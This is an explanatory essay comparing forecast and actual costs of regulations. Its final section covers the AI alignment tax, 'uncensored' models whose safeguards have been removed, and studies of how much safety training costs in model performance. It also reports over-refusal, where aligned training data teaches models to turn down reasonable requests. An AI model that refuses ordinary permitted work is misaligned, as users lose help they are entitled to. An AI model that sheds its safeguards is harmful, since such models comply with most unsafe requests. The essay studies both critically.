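Harrington and colleagues looked for every rule that had both an official cost forecast and a detailed later measurement, because two famous cases cannot show how forecasts usually turn out. They consulted more than 50 experts, some of whom recommended rules for which no detailed evidence turned up. For the 25 rules in the 1999 version of their study, they counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's own margin of error or, where the forecast was a single figure, within 25 per cent of it.

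| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The study's abstract reports six underestimates of total cost, but that figure is for cost per unit. Agencies underestimated total cost for only two rules, both small: a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a safety standard for powered platforms on tall buildings.

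Total costs were lower than predicted partly because some rules achieved less than planned. In 1978 OSHA expected companies to spend $150 million on equipment to reduce workers' exposure to lead. By 1994 they had spent about $20 million, because they relied on protective gear and hygiene instead of cleaning the air, and lead levels in the air still exceeded the limit. Harrington and colleagues wrote of such cases, "Society pays less, and it gets less". OSHA overestimated the reduction in exposure for five of its eight rules and never underestimated it. Neither OSHA nor the EPA consistently overestimated or underestimated unit costs. The EPA's estimates were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs in six cases out of seven.

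New technology was the most familiar reason that forecasts were too high. In 1986 no company could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, so analysts left it out of their estimates of the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting CFCs. From 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Analysts also missed existing technology. When OSHA estimated the cost of limiting formaldehyde in metal foundries, it overlooked low-formaldehyde substitutes that were already on sale, and its forecast of $11.4 million a year was nearly double the actual cost.

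The way agencies make rules also leads them to overestimate costs. Many laws require a regulator to name an available technology that can meet the standard, and the regulator then prices that technology. Firms will use it only if they find nothing cheaper, so the official figure is closer to a maximum than to an average. Agencies also soften rules at the last minute and don't always update the forecast. In one study of 12 rules, every rule changed during drafting in ways that saved money. When an estimate is much too low, companies complain and the agency corrects it, but nobody has the same incentive to point out an estimate that is much too high.

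The sample probably exaggerates the problem. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits or road tolls, and agencies overestimated the costs of seven of them. Such rules are a tiny share of regulation, but they are overrepresented in the sample because economists like to study them and permit markets leave a record of prices. Forecasts may also have improved. Agencies overestimated the total cost of all five federal rules from before 1981. Of the later federal rules that Harrington and colleagues could judge, the forecasts were too high for five, too low for two and accurate for four.

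Most of these studies, including the one by Harrington and colleagues, test regulators' forecasts, so they show little about the accuracy of industry's. The exceptions suggest that industry forecasts are worse. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, describes a study by Hart Hodges of mostly industry estimates for 12 rules. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. But Harrington and colleagues object that Hodges sometimes compared one forecast with a later one, and that he did not properly account for reductions that would have happened without the rule. Another study compared official and industry forecasts for 17 American rules on fuel and vehicle emissions. Both sides usually predicted larger price increases than buyers saw, and the EPA was usually closer. For California's low-emission vehicles, the industry predicted in 1994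 an extra cost of $788 a car, and the state regulator predicted $114. The regulator's later survey put it at $83.

A larger review by the White House budget office in 2005 found less of a pattern. Among 40 rules with comparable figures, agencies had overestimated costs for 16, underestimated them for 12 and been roughly right for 12. Nine of the studies in the sample came from the work of Harrington and colleagues, so the evidence was not wholly new.

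Fraas and colleagues (2021) examined why cost forecasts go wrong. They read 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the EPA expected. Common causes of error were engineering models that did not reflect how firms make choices, wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the rule, and unforeseen technology. These findings are stronger evidence than any count of total cost estimates that were too high or too low, since few of the studies measured total costs. Fraas and colleagues describe the older evidence that the EPA overestimates costs as only suggestive, because the reviews are small and reuse the same cases.

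Good data are scarce for practical reasons. Power stations report detailed figures to the government, so researchers study them far more than other industries. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, commissioned new studies of several agencies' rules, including eight on EPA rules, but only two of those eight measured costs after the fact. One paper from that programme, on air pollution rules of the 1990s, is titled *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan a rule's evaluation when they adopt it, so that they collect the data from the start.

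### Why an average ratio above one does not prove bias

Reviewers often divide the forecast cost of each rule by its later cost and average the results. Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that an average above one does not show that forecasters exaggerate.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a cost of 100, and the actual cost is equally likely to be 50 or 200. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 2 if the cost is 50 and 0.5 if it is 200. The average ratio is 1.25, so the forecaster appears to have overestimated by a quarter. But the average cost is 125, so the forecast was too low. The ratio of outcome to forecast also averages 1.25, which would suggest the opposite bias.

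The problem arises because a ratio can climb without limit when the actual cost is small, but can never fall below zero when the cost is large. Cheap outcomes therefore pull the average up more than expensive ones pull it down. If F is the forecast and C the actual cost, an unbiased forecast equals the average of C. Then:

average of (F ÷ C) = F × average of (1 ÷ C) ≥ F ÷ average of C = 1

The middle step is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. The two sides are equal only if the cost is certain in advance. In Simpson's example, the forecast is 100 and the cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The forecast equals the average cost, yet the average ratio of forecast to cost is 1.33.

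Simpson similarly argues that when forecasts are counted, most can turn out too high even if the forecasters were honest. Total cost is often the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and both are uncertain. Multiplying two uncertain numbers gives a few very large results, which raise the average above the typical result. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.25, and an honest forecaster who always predicted that average would be too high about 60 per cent of the time.

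As a better test, Simpson fitted a straight line to the forecast and actual costs of 18 rules from four countries:

actual cost = a + b × forecast cost

For unbiased forecasts, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Simpson estimated a at −0.09 and b at 0.95, and neither differed from these values by more than chance could explain. This doesn't prove that regulators are unbiased, because the sample is small, eight of the rules are Dutch, and only one came from the EPA. The individual forecasts were poor, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. Simpson concludes that the problem with official forecasts may be inaccuracy rather than bias.

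This objection is much less help to industry. Simpson left out Hodges's study because it used industry estimates, and calls its results unsurprising because companies have an incentive to overstate costs. If industry forecasts were right on average and costs were skewed, some forecasts should have been far too low. None of Hodges's 12 was, although 12 cases are few and Hodges may not have chosen them at random. The objection also concerns averages over many rules, so it is no defense of an individual forecast such as the one for vinyl chloride.

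### How lists of failed predictions choose their cases

Campaign groups have compiled many lists of industry forecasts that proved wrong. Lincoln adds up eight predictions to get 55.8 million jobs lost or threatened, nearly five times the number of unemployed Americans in 2013. Of these, 43 million come from one claim about lead in petrol. The vinyl chloride entry takes the top of Arthur D. Little's range, which described a total shutdown, and presents it as a forecast of the rule's effect. Two of the eight entries, on the minimum wage and family leave, are not about safety. Lincoln writes that none of the predictions proved remotely accurate, but a list of failures cannot show how often industry is wrong without a count of the predictions that came true.

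Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) goes further and claims that actual costs have "rarely, if ever" reached even the regulators' estimates. Work published years earlier by Harrington and colleagues contradicts this. Hospitals spent slightly more than OSHA had forecast on protecting workers from ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, and the high-mounted brake light on American cars cost about twice the official estimate.

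The three lists are also not independent evidence, because Pew Charitable Trusts cite the Public Citizen study for the general pattern of exaggeration and take one of their examples from Hodges. Some entries don't compare a forecast with an outcome. Pew contrast the car makers' estimate of $860 for a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases, with a figure of $288 from the National Academy of Sciences. But the academy published its figure in 1972, three years before most American cars had converters, so it was a forecast too. Pew's airbag entry, $800 predicted against about $300 in practice, is sounder, although the higher figure assumed low production volumes.

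Industry groups select their cases as well. In 1977 OSHA proposed a general policy for regulating substances that cause cancer, and the American Industrial Health Council submitted a cost estimate. According to Public Citizen, the council based its estimate on seven chemicals out of thousands of suspected carcinogens, chosen to show the greatest burden. Under cross-examination, the council admitted that choosing different chemicals could have produced a different estimate.

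## Rules that cost more than predicted

Lists of failed industry forecasts leave out the rules that cost more than governments predicted. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the clearest example. The EU's data protection law and the safety rules for US nuclear power plants also proved expensive, although researchers still disagree about how much of the expense the rules caused.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the $91,000 estimate

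Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Part (a) requires managers to assess these controls and report on them every year, and part (b) requires an independent auditor to attest to that assessment. To comply, companies spend money on documents, tests and auditors rather than new equipment, as they would under many AI laws.

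In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, estimated that 13,632 companies would each spend about 278 staff hours a year on the new reports. Congress's audit office, GAO, gave the total as $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. Once they had to pay, many companies ridiculed that figure as far too low, according to the finance magazine CFO.

In the winter of 2008–09, the SEC (2009) asked finance executives what they had spent before and after it eased the rule in 2007.

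| Companies and measure | Year before the 2007 changes | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' report and auditor, mean | $2.87 million | $2.33 million |
| Managers' report and auditor, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million |
| Managers' report only, mean | $425,000 | $336,000 |
| Managers' report only, median | $111,000 | $162,000 |

Companies that needed both the managers' report and the auditor spent an average of $2.87 million, more than 30 times the forecast. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the SEC had estimated only internal work, averaged over all public companies, while the survey figure includes auditors' fees and comes mostly from companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares. But even without the average audit fee of $821,000, these companies spent over 20 times the forecast. The estimate was much closer for the typical company that needed only the managers'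 report.

Staff time was the largest expense. Large companies paid more in dollars, but small ones paid more relative to their assets because some of the costs were fixed. At first, managers had little official guidance on how much testing was enough.

In 2007 the SEC issued such guidance and approved a new standard that let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks. The mean cost fell by 19 per cent within a year, and companies expected it to fall further, to $2.03 million. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because companies get better at the work with practice. The SEC's economists therefore compared companies in their second year under the auditor requirement, and found that they paid significantly less after the changes than second-year companies had paid before. First-year costs did not clearly fall, so the changes probably helped most once a company had set up its controls.

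The cost argument clearly changed this rule. The SEC's economists trace the 2007 changes to costs that people generally saw as unexpectedly high. Small-business advocates also quoted the discredited $91,000 figure when they asked for more time. The SEC kept postponing the auditor requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act. *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float* (Posner, 2011) explains that the act also ordered a study of relief for companies worth up to $250 million. SEC staff advised against exempting them.

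Of the executives surveyed, 73 per cent credited section 404 with better internal controls and 48 per cent with a better ability to prevent and detect fraud. Most of those who answered an optional question comparing costs and benefits still thought the costs were greater. The SEC also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts, who receive much of the benefit without paying for compliance. They generally said the rule had increased their confidence in the figures.

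### Apps and investment after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data firms hold about them, and requires firms to justify and document how they use it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Officials had presented the law partly as a way to save money. The European Commission's 2012 forecast focused on the cost of differing national rules and on cutting paperwork, according to CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator. The Commission expected businesses to save about €2.3 billion a year. In 2017, researchers outside government warned that small companies would spend an average of $550,000 on compliance, a forecast cited in Amazon (2025).

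Nobody has measured average spending well enough to check that forecast. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, cites a survey by the privacy software company DataGrail in which 74 per cent of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000. A study of Microsoft's cloud customers, which Johnson also describes, is better evidence because it used records of what firms did. It found that the law raised the cost of storing data as much as a 20 per cent tax would have.

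*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent.

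The apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage. Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the study, argued on a Technology Policy Institute podcast, *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), that the apps nobody launched were the greater loss. The study found that total use of new apps, adjusted for the growing number of Android users, fell by 45 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps. Usage would have fallen much less if developers could predict which apps would succeed, because the law would then have deterred mainly apps that few people wanted. The law therefore seemed to have prevented popular and unpopular apps alike. Using a model of how readily people switch between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

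The study's weakness is that it has no control group of similar apps that the law did not affect. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 per cent of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had affected the whole world, but the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

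Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google's removal of outdated apps might explain the fall in the number of apps on its store around the time the GDPR took effect. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out its first large purge of outdated apps. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on 29 March alone, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shrank by about a tenth afterwards, roughly as it had before the law.

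Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this doesn't show whether the law or Google's removals caused the exits. The removals explain the drop in new apps less well, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one.

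Studies of investment do have a control group, the United States. They use a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect of the law = (EU deals after − EU deals before) − (US deals after − US deals before)

Suppose that monthly deals fall from 100 to 90 in the EU and rise from 100 to 115 in the United States. The estimated loss is 25 deals, assuming that the EU would also have reached 115 without the law. But if five of the new American deals moved from the EU because of the law, both markets would have reached only 110 without it, and the real loss was 20.

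In November 2018 ITIF, the Washington think tank whose Center for Data Innovation later produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act, publicised an early finding from this method that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 per cent (ITIF 2018). That claim was premature, because the underlying paper could cover only a few months. The paper also found a much smaller drop of 18 per cent in the number of deals. The fall in deals was larger in the finished study, which had data up to April 2019 and found 26 per cent fewer monthly deals relative to the United States, according to the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

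Foreign investors seem to have withdrawn most. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent, while deals by EU investors fell by 13 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the effect weakened over time. A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), focuses more on how often Americans led or solely financed a deal, which also declined.

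The law also helped the largest suppliers of web technology, at least briefly. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for functions such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the big ones, including Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising. In his review, Johnson warns that weak enforcement may partly explain the rebound. Most firms in one survey said they were not ready when the law took effect, so the studies measure the cost of partial compliance.

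### The benefits that studies of the GDPR miss

The studies of apps and investment provide little evidence about the privacy that the GDPR protected. Acquisti (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, argues that economists have mostly measured the costs of privacy rules because costs are easier to measure. Investment databases show a change within months. The benefits may take years to appear, and they range from less identity theft to less discrimination in hiring, so they can't be added up in a common unit. Researchers also choose questions that they can answer precisely enough to publish. Acquisti gives the example of a study that found privacy protection can increase demand for Covid-19 vaccines but is titled "Privacy Regulation and Barriers to Public Health".

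The apps did become slightly less intrusive. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's contacts or location, fell from about half to 44 per cent after the law took effect, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. The study of Microsoft's cloud found a larger change, with EU firms storing 26 per cent less data by the law's second year than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

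CNIL's *The economic impact of GDPR, 5 years on* (2024) makes the same complaint as Acquisti. The regulator has since put a figure on one benefit, estimating that the duty to tell people about data breaches had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses in the EU, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL says that GDPR contributes to savings in cyber security*. CNIL enforces GDPR in France, so it has an interest in the result.

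Another approach is to ask people what privacy is worth to them. In a study that Johnson cites, Polish university students valued four of the new rights at €6.50 per person per month. If all of the roughly 450 million EU residents valued them at the same rate, the total would be about €35 billion a year, far more than the lost American investment. But students in one country don't reliably represent the whole EU, and people often name sums in surveys that they would never pay.

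### Nuclear power and rules that changed during construction

*Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compares forecast and actual costs for 75 American nuclear plants begun between 1966 and 1977. On average, the plants cost about three times the forecast, even excluding interest. But the utilities' forecasts covered the whole plant, so the overrun does not by itself show how much safety rules cost.

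The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation for most of the increase. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he argued that stricter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, on top of inflation. During the 1970s they had increased the steel in a plant by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent. Those increases are much too small to quadruple the cost, so Cohen's argument depends mostly on labour and delay. American utilities could start building from a preliminary design, and the regulator could impose new requirements on a half-built plant, as it did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Workers then had to tear out and replace finished work while the utility paid interest on its loans.

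In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues attribute a smaller share of the cost increase to regulation. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. The effects of regulation and low productivity are hard to separate, though, because inspections and quality records also slow work and require more supervisors.

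Costs can also rise sharply under more settled rules, as they did for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The regulator had approved the reactor's design before construction began, under a licensing system meant to prevent a repeat of the disruption of the 1970s. The project still finished about seven years late, in 2024, and its cost rose from around $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started before the detailed engineering was complete, factories delivered faulty components, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also slowed the work somewhat, since many design changes needed the regulator's approval.

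Experience abroad also suggests that safety rules need not raise costs sharply. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose less in most countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Critics replied that these figures leave out interest, and therefore much of the cost of delay.

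### What set these rules apart

An instrument could show whether a plant met the vinyl chloride limit, and engineers could look for the cheapest way to meet it. Section 404 requires a judgment about whether controls are effective, and the GDPR sometimes requires one about whether a firm's interest in using data outweighs a person's privacy. No instrument can settle either question, so a cautious firm may pay for more tests and legal advice than the law requires. Jia and colleagues note that start-ups could not be sure which products complied with the GDPR, and that many of the large platforms they relied on announced their own approach only around the deadline. The savings after the SEC's 2007 guidance suggest that a regulator can reduce this cost by explaining what is enough to comply.

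The cost of repeated work is harder to reduce. A car maker could design an airbag once and spread the expense over hundreds of thousands of cars, but a company must test its financial controls every year. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American nuclear plants of a given design cost more than the first, even though practice usually lowers costs. An AI law that required new tests and documents for every version of a model would also create a recurring expense, unless developers could automate the work.

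New software helped firms with some of the paperwork, and the number of companies selling privacy technology grew almost eightfold between 2017 and 2023, to 368. But software that records consent cannot replace the income a firm loses when users refuse it. In the survey of German app developers, 38 per cent of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue under the GDPR. The law was meant to restrict the use of personal data, so cheaper compliance could not remove that loss entirely.

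Changing a rule midway can also raise or lower costs. Nuclear regulators added requirements after utilities had poured the concrete, so the utilities had to pay for some of the work twice. The SEC relaxed its rule midway, and companies spent less.

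## Developer forums and the claim that safety training weakens models

Software developers who work with AI models often complain that safety training makes the models themselves worse, whereas a law like the GDPR mostly burdens a firm's staff and budget. Safety researchers had already discussed this problem as part of the alignment tax and looked for ways to reduce it. From 2023, developers on public forums made the same complaint more angrily, and some released models with the safety training removed.

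### A term from safety research

An aligned AI system is, roughly, one that does what people want without causing harm. *Alignment tax*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two approaches to the tax. One is to get companies to accept it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and the other is to develop methods that reduce it.

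In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. The piece was out by 6 January 2023, when LessWrong's *Alignment tax* page linked to it. The performance tax is how much worse a model does at a task than it would have done without alignment. The development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing the basic model and having a version fit to release.

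Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. He said the alignment work took about nine months the first time, but OpenAI could later do it in about three because it reused data and code.

Leike also proposed a way to put a price on lost performance, which is to count the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, but that is a slip. The model would have written one of the four answers anyway:

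extra computing = 10% × (4 − 1) = 30%

Leike thought even a 10 per cent tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI had released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people used those two, although Leike conceded that the products differed in other ways. His reasoning is close to the industry's argument about rivals, but it can also support regulation, because a rule that bound every developer would remove the advantage of skipping alignment work. Leike wrote that companies in such a market can't bear a large tax "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards".

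### "Lobotomized" and "uncensored" models

On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, a discussion titled *Uncensored* began around April 2023 on the page for a version of the chatbot Vicuna. "Why are all these models lobotomized", one user asked. Some blamed left-wing politics for the models' refusals, and others blamed companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. One user, who wanted help with fiction, wrote that most people were after sexual content and complained that ChatGPT had treated a request for romance stories as inappropriate. Another recommended a rival model as "One hundred percent better on every aspect" without giving test scores.

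A larger thread followed on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, around the end of May 2023. The user behnamoh complained of buggier code and shallower answers from OpenAI's best model in *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, which received 947 points from other users. One user replied, "We need to stop lobotomizing LLMs" (large language models). But the user who first wrote that OpenAI had "lobotomized" GPT-4 was complaining about the company's efforts to serve more customers, not about safety. Another suggested that the model might not have changed much and that people had started noticing its flaws once the novelty wore off.

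The best evidence in the thread came from a talk by Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who had early access to GPT-4 and asked successive versions to write code that draws a unicorn. According to a user who summarised the talk, the drawings improved at first and then got worse once OpenAI began to work on safety. The test at least compares versions of one model on one task. But the versions may have differed in ways unrelated to safety, drawing a unicorn tests very little of what a model can do, and outsiders could not repeat the test because the early versions were never public.

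The trade press soon turned such stories into a general claim. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models*, also from 2023, cites the unicorn story, complaints on Reddit and one uncensored model's high rank on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The leaderboard compares different models rather than the same model with and without refusals.

A handful of posts is also poor evidence of what developers in general believed. Satisfied users have little reason to start a thread, and a title about decline attracts people who have noticed one. The 947 points show that many readers found the question interesting, but not how many blamed safety training.

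Eric Hartford, one of the best-known makers of uncensored models, argued for them mainly on the grounds of user control rather than model performance. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want", and compared a model that refuses requests to a toaster that won't toast. Hartford also argued that developers who want to add their own values need a model without anyone else's. The description of QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored* gives the same purpose, which is to let users add alignment "of any sort" separately. Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a reply and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, commenting that both sides had a point but that "my argument is stronger and, of course, correct".

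Ordinary users often spoke of freedom too. In the Hugging Face discussion *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, one user defended such a model because people should be free "to choose their own values". None of these arguments depends on safety training reducing performance. Some forum advice has become more careful. In a later thread, *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware?*, a user asked for models with "No AI lobotomization", and the reply warned against taking "uncensored" to mean "smarter".

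### How common uncensored models are

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, and most repositories held a single model. By 9 September 2025 the repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though about a tenth of them had no download figures. They were a small share of the site, which had more than two million models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

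The number of distinct uncensored models is probably much lower than 8,608. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which don't necessarily mean that anyone had removed a safeguard. More than half of the repositories held files in a format suited to home computers, and many of these were repackaged copies of other models. Downloads don't equal users either, because one person may download the same model several times. The top 20 accounts had 86 per cent of the downloads, and one account hosted 1,593 repositories. New models appeared fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by the following summer.

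Sokhansanj gave a set of unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to 5 ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 74.1 per cent on average and the ordinary ones with 18.8 per cent. The test did not measure whether the modified models were better at reasoning or coding. Earlier studies that Sokhansanj cites found that models lost little general ability when researchers removed their safeguards. People who want to remove safeguards therefore give up little by doing so, but this is not evidence that the safeguards had weakened the models.

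### Early measurements

OpenAI measured a drop in performance in InstructGPT, which it presented in 2022. According to Leike, the first version did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation after its new training than before. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The new training taught the model to be helpful as well as safe, so the loss can't be attributed to safety training alone.

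The alignment tax was negative for most customers, because GPT-3 was hard to use before it learned to follow instructions. On average, human judges preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike warned that this result leaves out the effect of content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

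Later research found similar losses in other models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human ratings made a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tested. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work found the largest losses in smaller models. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate the losses in large ones.

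Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues tested the forums' complaint in *The Poison of Alignment* (2023). They tuned LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on a public dataset and conversations from the chatbot app GoatChat. They then repeated the tuning without the "aligned" answers, in which the assistant refused or held back information. Those answers made up about a third of the data. Most of the team worked for GOAT AI, which makes GoatChat.

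The tests were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and DROP (reading comprehension). The last column gives the loss as a share of the score without refusals.

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals | Loss from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 | 7% |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 | 4% |
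| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 | 25% |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 | 20% |

Bekbayev and colleagues reported that refusals in the training data made the model 4 to 33 per cent worse, but those figures are the gains from leaving refusals out, measured against the lower score. Measured against the higher score, the losses are 4 to 25 per cent. The largest loss is on HumanEval, where the model solved 15 problems with refusals in the data and 20 without, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance, because that test has almost 16,000 questions. But the researchers reported only one score for each version of the model, which doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

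Tuning made the model worse at programming and reading comprehension even when the data contained no refusals. Bekbayev and colleagues also say that users' requests in the "aligned" conversations were often not inappropriate, so the model was partly learning to turn down reasonable questions. They did not measure whether the refusals made it safer. The experiment is good evidence that careless refusals in the data can damage a small model, but much weaker evidence about careful safety training.

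### Larger losses in reasoning models

The first measurements of a safety tax on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, supported the complaint much more strongly than the forums had. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tested it before and after this training on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500).

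The size of the loss depended on the safety examples. In one set, DirectRefusal, each example gave a short, fixed line of thought and then a flat refusal. Training on it lowered the model's average score from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, below the 40.8 per cent of the ordinary model that s1.1-32B was built from. With SafeChain, a set whose examples reason at length about the request, the average fell only to 56.3 per cent. But DirectRefusal also cut the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent, while SafeChain cut it only to 30.8 per cent.

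The training that made the model better at reasoning had also made it much less safe. The ordinary model, without that training, had given harmful answers to only 16.7 per cent of the questions.

Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies make such models. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight powerful chips and included no practice at reasoning. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek says it refined its R1 model's reasoning in the same stage of training that made the model more helpful and harmless. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer adds safety training at the end without protecting the model's other abilities.

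Huang and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek lost 15.2 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal but only 1.0 with SafeChain. One possible reason is that a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they may have resembled what the model would have written itself. However, SafeChain reduced the model's harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain and became no safer.

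In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on s1.1-7B, a smaller model in the same series. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, rejected rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it on the rest. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut this to 18.5 per cent, while training on the rewritten ones cut it to 48.7. The rewritten examples improved safety almost as much as the originals, raising the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 38.3 per cent to 96.3, compared with 99.5 for the originals.

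Rewriting helped less with a dataset called STAR-1, recovering only 3.4 points. With each of the three datasets that Xie and colleagues tried, the model still scored 9 to 16 points below where it started. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. The model may therefore have already been able to identify harmful requests, and needed only training to refuse them.

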